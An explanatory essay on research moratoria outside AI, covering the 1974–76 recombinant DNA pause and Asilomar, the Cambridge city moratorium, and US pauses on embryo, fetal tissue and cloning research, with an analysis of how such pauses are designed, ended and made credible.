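# Time-limited research moratoria outside AI and what they teach about credible demands for a pause

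## What a research moratorium is and what makes one credible

A research moratorium, or pause, is a halt to a defined line of research that its backers present as temporary. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016), a legal study of twelve past moratoria, traces the term to Roman law, where it meant a delay in payment that an emperor granted to debtors. People later used it for the suspension of almost any activity. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different species) in 1974, nuclear powers have stopped testing weapons, and the US government has withheld money from research on dangerous viruses. Some of these halts ended within a year or two, while others have run for decades.

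When someone calls for a temporary halt to research, the people affected must judge whether that person really means it to be temporary. Scientists have to decide whether to keep a team together or move to another field, while people who fear the research have to decide whether to accept a pause or hold out for something stricter. Both groups can go only by the terms on offer and by what happened the last time somebody made a similar promise. That history matters again because people are now making such requests about artificial intelligence (AI). They include the signatories in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* and the head of the AI company Anthropic, whose call for a coordinated slowdown appears in Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026).

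### Bans, funding pauses and voluntary agreements

A ban is a halt that its backers present as lasting. The label is a poor guide to how long a halt will last, since a parliament can repeal a ban and a moratorium can outlive the people who called it. In 1997 the physician Robert Cook-Deegan reviewed the American record in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, written for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission (NBAC), which was then advising the US government on human cloning. He found that some politicians used "moratorium" to mean a real suspension pending further study, while others used it to mean "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

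A more useful test is who has to act before the research can start again. In 1985 the Council for Responsible Genetics, an advocacy group, urged US officials to ban changes to human DNA that children would inherit. The government's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee kept milder wording in its guidelines, which said it would "not at present entertain" such proposals. Germany made such changes a crime. The American committee could reopen the question by announcing a new policy, whereas the German parliament would have had to amend a statute. Cook-Deegan preferred the American wording for that reason, though he also called its effect over ten years a de facto ban. In SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* (2025), an article on proposals to restrict solar geoengineering, Josh Horton makes the general point that a moratorium amounts to a ban if the conditions for lifting it are so demanding or vague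 that nobody could meet them.

How a moratorium is enforced determines whom it reaches. A statute can bind everyone in a country, but a funding pause leaves privately or foreign-funded work untouched. This was one reason a majority of the President's Council on Bioethics, a US advisory body, asked for a law when it proposed a four-year moratorium on cloning embryos for medical research. In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the Council warned that withholding federal money would have no effect on private laboratories. A funding pause can even reduce a government's control over the research, because officials lose track of work that moves to private clinics.

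Researchers can also agree among themselves to stop. Hank Greely, in Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), distinguishes a funding moratorium imposed by a government from a decision by scientists to suspend their own work until they have met to discuss it. NBAC's *Legal and Policy Considerations* (1997) points out that voluntary agreements have met less resistance than government prohibitions. They may also last longer in the United States, because they are largely immune from constitutional challenge. They are hard to enforce, however. The commission had no good count of the laboratories that could attempt human cloning, but it cited a Cornell biologist's published estimate that at least ten American fertility clinics had the technology. Professional societies could do little to a clinic that ignored them. Cook-Deegan concluded that the research moratoria he studied "work well in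 general but may be violated by isolated individuals". A few violations may matter little if the harm is local, but a great deal if one experiment could harm people everywhere.

### The parts of a pause

Herzog and Parson describe every moratorium by its scope, its actors and the conditions for ending it. Each of these involves smaller choices, and a proposal can be precise about some and omit others. The table lists these choices and illustrates them with an invented case in which a country halts the release of gene-edited mosquitoes.

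| Part | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | The person or body that asks for the pause or declares it | The health minister |
| Enforcer | Whoever can make others comply | An environment agency with power to fine |
| Scope | The activities a pause covers, as its text defines them | All outdoor releases, but no laboratory work |
| Exemption | Permission for work that falls within the scope to continue during the pause | Releases to fight a declared malaria outbreak |
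| Stated length | The period for which the caller says the pause will run | Three years |
| Exit criterion | The event, finding or decision that is supposed to end the pause | A finding that the edited genes do not spread beyond the release site |
| Judge | Whoever decides whether events have met the exit criterion | A panel of ecologists and doctors |
| Default at expiry | What happens if nobody decides anything when the stated period runs out: the work resumes or the halt continues | Releases may resume |

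Even the first line of the table can be disputed. In 1999 twelve member states of the European Union, enough to block approvals, announced that they would stop authorising genetically modified crops until the Union had stricter rules. The EU's official position is that no moratorium ever existed. Herzog and Parson give this denial as one reason the halt did little to settle the argument about risk, because nobody had acknowledged it as time set aside for that purpose.

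Scope is hard to write because drafters have to describe experiments that nobody has yet devised. Cook-Deegan gives an example from 1995, when researchers proposed moving the nucleus of a mother's egg into a donor's egg to prevent a disease that mothers pass on through mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own genes. Several countries had already prohibited inheritable genetic changes. Their lawmakers had been thinking of gene splicing, but Cook-Deegan judged that the new method was very likely a crime in Germany anyway. Herzog and Parson argue that a pause meant to manage risk must cover the dangerous activity without stopping the research needed to assess the danger. A scope wide enough to stop that research also keeps people from gathering the evidence they need to end the pause.

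Exempt work differs from work outside a moratorium's scope because somebody has to grant the exemption. Whoever grants exemptions can narrow the pause case by case without changing its text. Generous exemptions may let valuable work continue, but they may also leave very little paused.

A moratorium's default at expiry, meaning what happens if nobody acts, gets less attention than its stated length but often matters more. The President's Council on Bioethics was unusually explicit that the moratorium should lapse after four years if Congress took no further action. Supporters of the halt would therefore have had to win a new vote to extend it. If the moratorium had instead continued by default, researchers would have had to win a vote to end it. Legislatures find it easier to do nothing than to pass a law on a divisive subject, so the side the default favours has a large advantage.

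### Three ways to end a pause

A pause can end on a set date, when a condition is met, or when a named body decides to end it. In the mosquito case, the government could halt releases until 1 January 2030, until cage trials have shown that the edited genes die out within ten generations, or until the national biosafety board votes to allow them again.

A date is the easiest of these to check. Lawmakers can set one with a sunset clause, under which a rule lapses on a given date unless they renew it. NBAC considered a provision of this kind essential for a law on human cloning, because legislators could not foresee where the science would go. It also recognized that any number of years is arbitrary and may run out before anyone has learned anything new.

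A condition ties the end of the pause to its purpose, but people can dispute whether it has been met, especially when their real objection is to something else. Commercial whaling is the clearest case in Herzog and Parson. While the whaling moratorium was in force, a scientific committee repeatedly reported that some species could be hunted without risk of extinction. Opponents of whaling, many of whom object to killing whales on principle, responded by criticising the committee's methods, and the reports did not bring the two sides closer.

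Letting a named body decide when a moratorium ends allows for judgement, which neither a date nor a fixed test can supply. Trust in the moratorium then depends on who appoints the body's members, what standard they apply, and whether they have to meet at all. When the US government paused funding for certain virus experiments in 2014, Scientific American reported that the White House would wait for the advice of two expert bodies before deciding "whether and how" to lift the pause. This was expected to take about a year, but that estimate was not binding.

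Designers can combine the three. In *Recommendations of the Commission* (1997), NBAC proposed a legal ban on creating a child by cloning, to be reviewed after three to five years. An oversight body would report on the science and ethics before the period ended. This gives legislators a deadline and a report to read before it, but it cannot make them read the report or agree with it.

### The two doubts

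A pause, or a demand for one, is credible when the people affected believe that the pause will be kept while it lasts and will end on the terms stated. Those people have different fears about it.

Researchers whose work a pause would stop fear that it will never end. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist whose work was at stake in the 2014 funding pause, told reporters that he hoped important research would not be "delayed indefinitely". Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, objected in 2019 to a proposed moratorium on creating gene-edited children partly because it might be "of indefinite length". Landon Getz and Graham Dellaire, in The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, called this something of a straw man, since the proposal was for a temporary halt. But calling a halt temporary does not answer the doubt about whether it will actually end.

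There are grounds to fear that a moratorium will become permanent. Some groups that call for moratoria say openly that they want a permanent ban. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that helped to organise a call for enforceable moratoria on gene-edited babies, states in *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* that it has always wanted one. This is not dishonest, but a researcher who reads it will wonder what evidence could persuade the group to let a pause end. Herzog and Parson also describe a moratorium that became permanent. Governments had suspended the dumping of low-level radioactive waste at sea while experts assessed the risks. The experts' findings stayed ambiguous, but opponents of dumping built enough political support to turn the suspension into a prohibition regardless of the findings.

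Those who want protection fear that researchers will evade the pause, or that it will end with nothing changed. The fertility clinics that worried NBAC illustrate the danger of evasion. The danger that nothing will change is harder to detect, because scientists can support a pause for different reasons. They may share the concern about risk, but Herzog and Parson observe that they may also want to calm public fears and keep outsiders from imposing heavier restrictions. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart until the pause is over. Even a pause that is fully credible, in the sense that it ends exactly when its backers said it would, can disappoint the people who asked for it if nobody used the time to write safety rules or measure the risk.

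The rule for ending a moratorium can reassure researchers but worry people who want protection from the research, or the reverse. Suppose a government halts a line of experiments for one year, after which work resumes automatically. A laboratory director can plan around that, because the staff stay and no committee has to be persuaded of anything. But the laboratory need only wait, and if the safety study takes eighteen months, work will restart before the results are in. Suppose instead that the halt lasts until an independent panel finds the experiments safe. Delay then no longer favours the laboratory, but the director faces a panel that may be slow to meet and a standard that may rise each time somebody comes close to it.

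The same conflict affects the other terms. Herzog and Parson expect people who object to the research on principle to press for a broad scope and strict conditions for ending the moratorium, and supporters of the research to press for the reverse. NBAC acknowledged that its own sunset clause would give up some of the public confidence that a prohibition had gained. The President's Council argued that without a moratorium few supporters of cloning research would have much reason to help build a system of regulation. That is plausible, but a moratorium that lapses by itself weakens the incentive, because supporters who expect it to lapse can wait out the four years. A longer period with a firm date, a report due before it and a clear default may reduce the disagreement between the two sides, but no date or test will resolve it for people who object on principle.

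The evidence on how well such designs work in practice is historical, and scholars have studied it surprisingly little. Herzog and Parson found no study before their own that compared more than two moratoria. The cases can be compared by what those who called the pause promised about its length and end, what then happened to the research and to the work of making it safer, and who decided the pause was over and on what grounds.

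How people cite a moratorium after it ends also matters, because it becomes evidence in the dispute about the next one. Opponents of a new pause may cite one that overran as proof that "temporary" means permanent, while opponents of the research may cite one that ended quietly, even the same one, as proof that only stricter limits will work.

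## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 to 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces into one molecule. When they put that molecule into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it each time it divides, so the scientists have a ready supply of the genes in the molecule.

The researchers doing recombinant DNA work were the first to worry about it. In 1971 the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, feared that the bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into people. Berg was indignant, according to *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025), a history of the affair, but he dropped that part of the work. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier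 way to join DNA, and scientists were phoning Berg for materials for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". Researchers at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

### The Berg letter

Berg's committee replied with a letter in the journal Science on 26 July 1974. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

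- building new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and can pass to one another) that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have, or combinations of resistance unknown in nature;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The letter's signatories asked only for caution about a third kind of work, joining DNA from animal cells to bacterial DNA. They said such plans should be "carefully weighed" because animal DNA often contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. All other recombinant DNA research fell outside the pause, so later accounts that call the letter a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, as many do, make its scope sound much wider than it was. The signatories also conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists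 might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

The letter set no end date, and it described the exit criterion in two ways. Near the beginning, Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to wait until the hazards were "better evaluated" or until there were adequate methods to stop the molecules spreading. In the last sentence, they asked only for "attempts" to evaluate the hazards and "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The pause could have lasted for years under a strict reading of the first version or ended after one good discussion under a lenient reading of the second, and the letter did not say who would choose between them.

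The committee did, however, call for scientists from all over the world to meet "early in the coming year" to review the evidence and decide how to deal with the hazards. The idea came from James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and one of the eleven signatories, who according to Distillations wanted to limit the delay. Researchers who paused their experiments therefore knew roughly when their colleagues would discuss letting them resume.

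Compliance seems to have been complete. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Grace (2015) agrees in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study written to inform work on AI risk. The letter did not provide for inspections, so these accounts show only that no breach came to light.

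Several things made it easy to comply. Very few people could do the experiments, and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that with "a very tiny number of people" in the field it was possible to keep things under control. Cohen and Boyer, whose method everyone wanted to use, had signed the letter themselves. In the United States most of the money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, so a scientist who defied the letter would have had to keep asking a disapproving funder for grants. The promised meeting also ended only seven months after the letter, so a laboratory could work on something else in the meantime without losing its staff or its place in the field.

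### From a halt to graded containment at Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers chose the guests, most of whom were scientists who used the technique, were considering it or knew something about its hazards.

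Before the conference, small groups of specialists had drafted proposals on plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The participants then spent three days discussing them and came close to deadlock. Watson wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. On the last evening a group of lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable if an accident hurt somebody. Berg recalled that this "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers stayed up that night writing a provisional statement. The next morning the participants argued over it section by section and voted on the amended proposals by a show of hands.

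A large majority agreed that most of the research could go ahead with proper containment. Grace records that Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document. Watson and Cohen had called for the pause but opposed the terms on which it ended.

The published statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), was based on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Physical containment meant barriers such as filters and air locks. Biological containment meant that the bacteria, and the plasmids or viruses used to carry DNA into them, could not survive or spread outside the laboratory. The statement sorted experiments into four levels.

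| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals that make no dangerous product | Restricted access; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from mammals and birds, or from most animal viruses, in bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps microbes in; weakened bacteria |
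| High | Some transfers of genes that could make a bacterium more dangerous | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of air and waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

A few experiments stayed on hold because no existing laboratory could contain them safely. These involved DNA from highly dangerous microbes, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than ten litres that might make harmful products. The participants had therefore replaced the original pause with a narrower one and a set of rules. They had not shown that the experiments were harmless, and they admitted in their statement that early estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive". But the rules gave them a way to work without knowing whether the experiments were harmless, which roughly satisfied the second half of the letter's first test.

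### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted interim rules based on the Asilomar statement almost at once, and federally funded laboratories could resume most of the work. The committee then took more than a year to write full guidelines, which the NIH released on 23 June 1976. They graded physical containment from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, the airlocks and showers used for the most dangerous microbes. A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, graded how weak the *E. coli* had to be. EK2 required a strain so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

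Scientists with NIH grants had to follow these rules, while others did so voluntarily. In *Dealing With Experts* (1977), written for the radical group Science for the People, Bob Park and Scott Thacher saw a conflict of interest in how the NIH had drafted the rules. They pointed out that most members of the drafting panel already used the technique or planned to.

The NIH guidelines proved harder to relax than to write. They could be amended, but LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, thinks their main fault was the lack of a clear process for timely revision, so that a proposal to relax a rule could look like an attempt to break it. He makes this argument in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, was complaining that the rules were being relaxed too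 slowly. The NIH had by then broadened the committee's membership, and in the early 1980s it relaxed the rules quickly as experience suggested that the dangers were small. By about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. Walters estimates that the whole episode, including the rules, delayed the field by two or three years at most.

### The Cambridge moratorium

On the day the NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, had asked in the press whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". At a second hearing on 7 July 1976, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work requiring P3 or P4 containment. Less hazardous experiments continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts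 Institute of Technology (MIT). Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) objected that these might be riskier for residents than the paused work, since scientists were doing them with almost no physical barriers.

The council also asked for a review board. The city manager, James Sullivan, appointed local residents, including a nurse, a nun, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who ran a business, to assess whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. He explained his choice in a City of Cambridge letter of August 1976. He had decided against mixing supporters and opponents of the research because each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also decided against a panel of scientists because the question had reached the city through scientists' disagreement, and he doubted that he could find experts without fixed views.

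In September the council voted unanimously to extend its three-month ban by another three months, partly because it wanted to see an environmental impact statement from the NIH. The extension caused little anger. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban*, a leading member of the board said that his group and the scientists had agreed on it before the council voted. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who defended the research, said he was "fully sympathetic". The scientists could see that the board was working and would soon finish.

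The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* recounts that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. Its members visited laboratories and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates. In their report of 21 December 1976, they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than those of the NIH. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, published the week of the council's vote, reported that Vellucci proposed a complete ban on 7 February 1977 and lost. All nine councillors, including Vellucci, then voted for an ordinance based on the board's report, though he filed an affidavit to record his opposition.

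The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Laboratories doing P3 work had to use bacteria of at least the EK2 standard and monitor for their escape, including into workers' intestines. A city committee reviewed each proposal, and violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure. If the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, the committee had to approve the change before it took effect in Cambridge.

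The ordinance had no expiry date and prohibited any experiment that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 bacteria. The moratorium on P3 research had ended much as its backers had promised, but the council had turned the temporary halt on P4 research into a ban.

### Scientists and citizens as judges

The two pauses make an unusually good comparison. The scientists' pause lasted seven months and the city's two terms totaled six, and both ended with permission to continue most of the research under containment. The judges at Asilomar were mostly scientists who wanted to do the experiments, while those in Cambridge were residents with no professional stake in the research, who advised elected councillors.

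The Cambridge board's members mastered the technical material and let the research proceed under tighter rules, although the mayor wanted a ban. Many scientists had expected lay judges to be a disaster, and Sidney Udenfriend, who sat on the NIH committee, feared "brush fires" if communities took part in such decisions. The board's record gives little support to that fear. Sheldon Krimsky, a board member, wrote in comments printed with Park and Thacher's article that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy and theory, with little hard data. That doubt led to the extra monitoring in the ordinance. Citizens had less reason than the scientists to accept a reassuring argument or to hurry.

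The board started with advantages, however. The NIH guidelines already existed, so it could amend them instead of writing its own, and it could call on distinguished local scientists from both sides. Park and Thacher, who admired the result, warned that it depended on a city manager willing to choose independent people, which other places could not count on. The case shows that researchers can accept a pause that outsiders decide when to end, at least when the outsiders have a narrow question and a few months to answer it. Because it is a single success in a university city, it does not show that lay panels generally behave this way.

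### The dispute over Asilomar as a model

Scientists and campaigners have cited Asilomar ever since, including in the debates over heritable genome editing and AI. In February 2025 about 300 people met there to mark the fiftieth anniversary. *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025) reports that the historian Luis Campos, who led the organisers, opened the meeting by describing three rival versions of the story. Some people remember Asilomar as a model of self-government, some as a needless disruption of good science, and others as an elite's attempt to escape outside control.

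Scientists called, kept and ended the pause on their own, and they designed the rules, but the NIH enforced those rules with public money. When Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation in 1980, the agency penalised him through his grants. Fear of legislation also helped. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) argues that the participants in 1975 accepted reform because they expected federal rules to be worse. Cambridge did pass a law, contrary to the National Library of Medicine's history, which states that none of the legal controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators were enacted. The record therefore supports a more limited claim than *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016), which uses the history of the NIH guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate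 themselves effectively, despite later failures that suggest otherwise.

The conditions that made self-government work have also weakened. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that at a reunion in 2000, many of the original organisers and a wider group of scholars agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and commercial ties had given scientists conflicts of interest. Money was already involved by the time of the 1975 conference. Cobb writes that a few weeks beforehand, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on the key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quick.

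Watson became the best-known critic among the letter's signers. He thought himself a "jackass" for signing it and called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". Thirty years later, in *Dangers in the lab?*, he recalled telling his colleagues, "When you have no quantitative estimate of the risk, you shouldn't regulate." He complained that it took two years before scientists could do ordinary recombinant work and four before they could study cancer viruses. When an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he would call for the moratorium again, he said it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would answer now.

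Watson was right that the feared dangers did not appear. But most of the delay he described came from the guidelines that followed the pause, and the pause itself lasted only seven months. His rule would also exempt every new technology from regulation when people know least about it. Walters argues more convincingly that nobody in 1973 or 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm, and that caution was reasonable given what people knew then. Fredrickson, who defended the guidelines for years, concedes to the critics in his preface that the restrictions agreed at Asilomar "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks".

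Other critics object to what the organisers left out. The 1975 agenda excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans, as Grace notes, and concentrated on laboratory accidents. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke on the last evening, told the scientists that their group was "not competent" to weigh the experiments' risks against their benefits, because that was a decision for society. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and society, has developed this objection furthest. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), he argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to self-regulation, in which scientists secure public trust by governing themselves. In earlier work, summarised by Blue and Hogan, he argued that this approach gets democracy wrong, because the public should help decide what a technology is for and not leave it only to the people who stand to profit.

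The organisers gave outsiders some access by holding a session on law and ethics and admitting the press. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) treats the meeting as a public act, in which scientists took responsibility by talking about it in front of witnesses. Those witnesses had no vote, however. Berg argued that the conference succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that experts could do something about. His defence has merit, because a meeting that had also tried to settle the future of human genetic engineering would probably not have agreed on rules in four days, and the pause would have had no clear end. The narrow agenda left the larger questions to others, and the Cambridge board did not answer them either. Its members wrote that the social and ethical issues went beyond their task, though they insisted that decisions about risk "must not be adjudicated within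 the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

The organisers of the anniversary meeting took the opposite approach. They invited social scientists, activists, artists, Indigenous people and about sixty younger researchers, and let them discuss subjects from bioweapons to the ownership of genetic resources. Cobb, who took part, reports that no single conclusion was possible. Instead, the participants published 27 "entreaties", each supported by at least a tenth of those present. Despite the broad guest list, they held no debate on human genetic engineering and said little about gain-of-function research, which the organisers had proposed as a topic.

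## US moratoria on embryo, fetal tissue and cloning research

Scientists could end the recombinant DNA pause by agreeing on containment, because its supporters mainly feared accidents. In the same years, American politicians began to halt research on human fetuses and embryos, where the main objection was moral. Many opponents thought it wrong to use or destroy human life at its earliest stages, however carefully scientists worked.

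The earliest of these halts ended much as promised. In 1974, after press reports of experiments on aborted fetuses led to street protests, Congress barred most research on living fetuses before or after an abortion until a new national commission made recommendations, which were due in four months. Cook-Deegan recounts that many protesters expected a whitewash and many scientists feared an overreaction. The commission instead recommended allowing research that was meant to benefit the fetus or posed only minimal risk, and applying the same standard whether or not the woman planned to have an abortion. The government wrote most of these recommendations into its regulations.

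### How a review rule became a ban

The commissioners knew that fixed rules would not suit every case, so they also recommended a standing body that could approve exceptions. Under the regulations that followed, the government could fund research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, only after an Ethics Advisory Board had reviewed the proposal. In *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, published on 4 May 1979, the Board concluded that the government could ethically fund some IVF research.

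No health secretary accepted that advice. In 1980 the government diverted the board's budget to a new presidential commission on bioethics, which could study general questions but did not review individual projects. The board closed without approving any IVF applications, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights.

The regulation stayed in force, so scientists who wanted federal money for IVF research still needed review by a board that no longer existed, and no other body could let the work through. Because no official had announced a ban, none had to defend one. People often called the result a de facto moratorium, but Cook-Deegan insists that it was a ban. It had no stated length and no criterion for ending it.

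Nobody seems to have planned this in 1980, but it lasted because officials kept declining to act. Any health secretary could have appointed a new board. Otis Bowen, who held the post under President Reagan, decided to do so but left office just before he could sign the charter. Congress repeated the mistake in 1985, when it imposed a moratorium on fetal research that added any risk for the fetus and assigned a new congressional committee to review the risk standard. The committee worked for eight months and lost its funding in 1989 without issuing a report, while the moratorium continued.

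IVF flourished in private clinics, which paid for their research from patients' fees and donations. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in 1988 that by not funding this research, the government had given up its most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

Congress removed the review requirement in a law dated 10 June 1993 (HHS, *Statute on Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research*, 1993). Grant applications began to arrive that summer, BioWorld reported, but NIH officials were uneasy about funding embryo research without guidelines and set up an advisory panel. The panel recommended allowing scientists to create embryos for some research. On 2 December 1994, hours after the NIH's outside advisers endorsed the panel's report, President Clinton refused to allow federal funding for creating embryos for research.

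Congress went further and, from the 1996 budget onwards, barred the NIH from funding any research that destroys embryos. Embryo researchers had waited thirteen years for the government to lift an earlier, unannounced ban, and this deliberate one followed within three years. The provision lapses with each year's budget unless Congress renews it, so in form it is a one-year pause, but Cook-Deegan thought its sponsors plainly intended a permanent ban. Congress later used the same kind of annual provision against heritable genome editing.

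### The fetal tissue panel

The lack of a board also affected the next dispute. In 1987 neurosurgeons at the NIH wanted to transplant fetal nerve tissue into the brain of a patient with Parkinson's disease. The disease destroys the cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain needs to control movement. Fetal cells divide quickly and adapt to new surroundings, so they might replace the lost cells. James Wyngaarden, the NIH director, had the authority to approve the operation himself, according to Childress in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*. He referred it to his superiors because of its "potential for publicity and controversy".

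On 22 March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, suspended federal funding for transplants that used tissue from induced abortions. He had no ethics board to consult, so he told the NIH to convene outside experts to answer ten questions from him, mostly about links with abortion. The suspension was narrow. The NIH had spent about $11.2 million on 116 projects that used fetal tissue in the previous budget year, and most could continue because they did not involve transplants. The suspension also allowed transplants of tissue from miscarriages, though much of that tissue was unsuitable.

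The NIH chose 21 panellists, chaired by a retired Republican judge who opposed abortion. On 5 December 1988 they voted 18–3 that federal funding was "acceptable public policy" if researchers followed certain safeguards. A woman would have to consent to the abortion before anyone raised donation, and she could not choose who received the tissue or be paid for it.

Childress, who sat on the panel, explains that the majority included people who thought abortion was immoral but believed these rules could separate it from the use of the tissue. Two of the dissenters, James Bopp and James Burtchaell, replied that researchers who relied on abortion clinics for tissue became complicit in the abortions. The NIH director's advisory committee unanimously approved the panel's report and recommended lifting the moratorium.

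The experts had done what Windom asked, but he left office that month without acting on their answers. On 2 November 1989 the new health secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended the moratorium "indefinitely". Fletcher (1992), a bioethicist who had worked at the NIH, sets out and criticises Sullivan's reasons in *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*. Sullivan argued that the administration and Congress opposed paying for anything that might "encourage or promote abortion". He doubted that clinics could keep the decision to donate separate from the decision to abort, since the tissue spoils quickly and they would have to ask about donation before the operation. He added that private funders could support the research instead. Fletcher objects that private funding would not make the research acceptable if it was wrong.

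James Mason, Windom's successor, told Congress that "indefinitely" was a legal term that left some room for new information. A source in the Public Health Service explained that a permanent ban would have required formal rulemaking with public comment, and opponents of the pause could have challenged it in court. A lawyer at the health department had already warned that even the extension stood on a "shaky legal base". Officials therefore had a practical reason to keep calling the halt a moratorium, whether or not they expected it to end.

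They also set a standard of proof that nobody could meet. The panel had found no sign that thirty years of research with fetal tissue had led women to have abortions. At a hearing on 2 April 1990, Mason conceded that he had no evidence of this either, but argued that a successful treatment would create a much stronger inducement. That was a reasonable worry, and Fletcher proposed testing it by interviewing women during abortion counselling. But Mason had also written that his department would refuse funding if "just one additional fetus were lost" because of the transplants, and no survey could rule out a single case.

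Politics ended the moratorium. According to the NIH's *Report to Congress* (1999), the House voted to overturn the moratorium in July 1991 and the Senate in April 1992, President Bush vetoed the bill that June, and Clinton lifted the moratorium on 22 January 1993, two days after taking office. The NIH then based its interim guidelines on the panel's 1988 recommendations, which Sullivan had set aside in 1989. In the *National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act*, which also ended the IVF review rule, Congress declared that the panel's report would count as the report of an ethics advisory board.

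The pause did not stop private transplants, but it delayed the trials that could show whether they worked. According to the *Report to Congress*, most earlier studies outside the NIH had no control groups, and they differed too much for their results to be combined. The first federally funded trial found that transplants improved movement in some patients but did not appear to help those over 60. Government auditors checked the projects in 1996 and found no reported violations of the rules on acquiring tissue.

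The review board returned under President Trump. In June 2019 the health department stopped the NIH's own scientists from using tissue from induced abortions and sent new proposals from outside researchers to an ethics board, according to the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Regulation of Human Fetal Tissue Research in the United States*. The NIH later dropped the arrangement, a decision that the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *NIH Revokes Ethics Advisory Board* laments. This time officials abolished the review requirement along with the board, so the lack of a board did not block funding.

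### The cloning proposals of 1997 and 2002

After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, the bioethics commission NBAC proposed a ban on cloning children, with a sunset clause of three to five years. President Clinton sent Congress a bill along these lines. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, explained that Congress would revisit the question after five years and that the commission would issue a new report six months before then.

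Some opponents of cloning thought the sunset clause defeated the purpose of the ban. The campaign organisation now called the ETC Group said, "A five year ban is no ban at all." Its staff predicted that the law would calm the public, then expire just as commercial cloning became possible, passing the moral burden to another president. Congress did not enact the bill.

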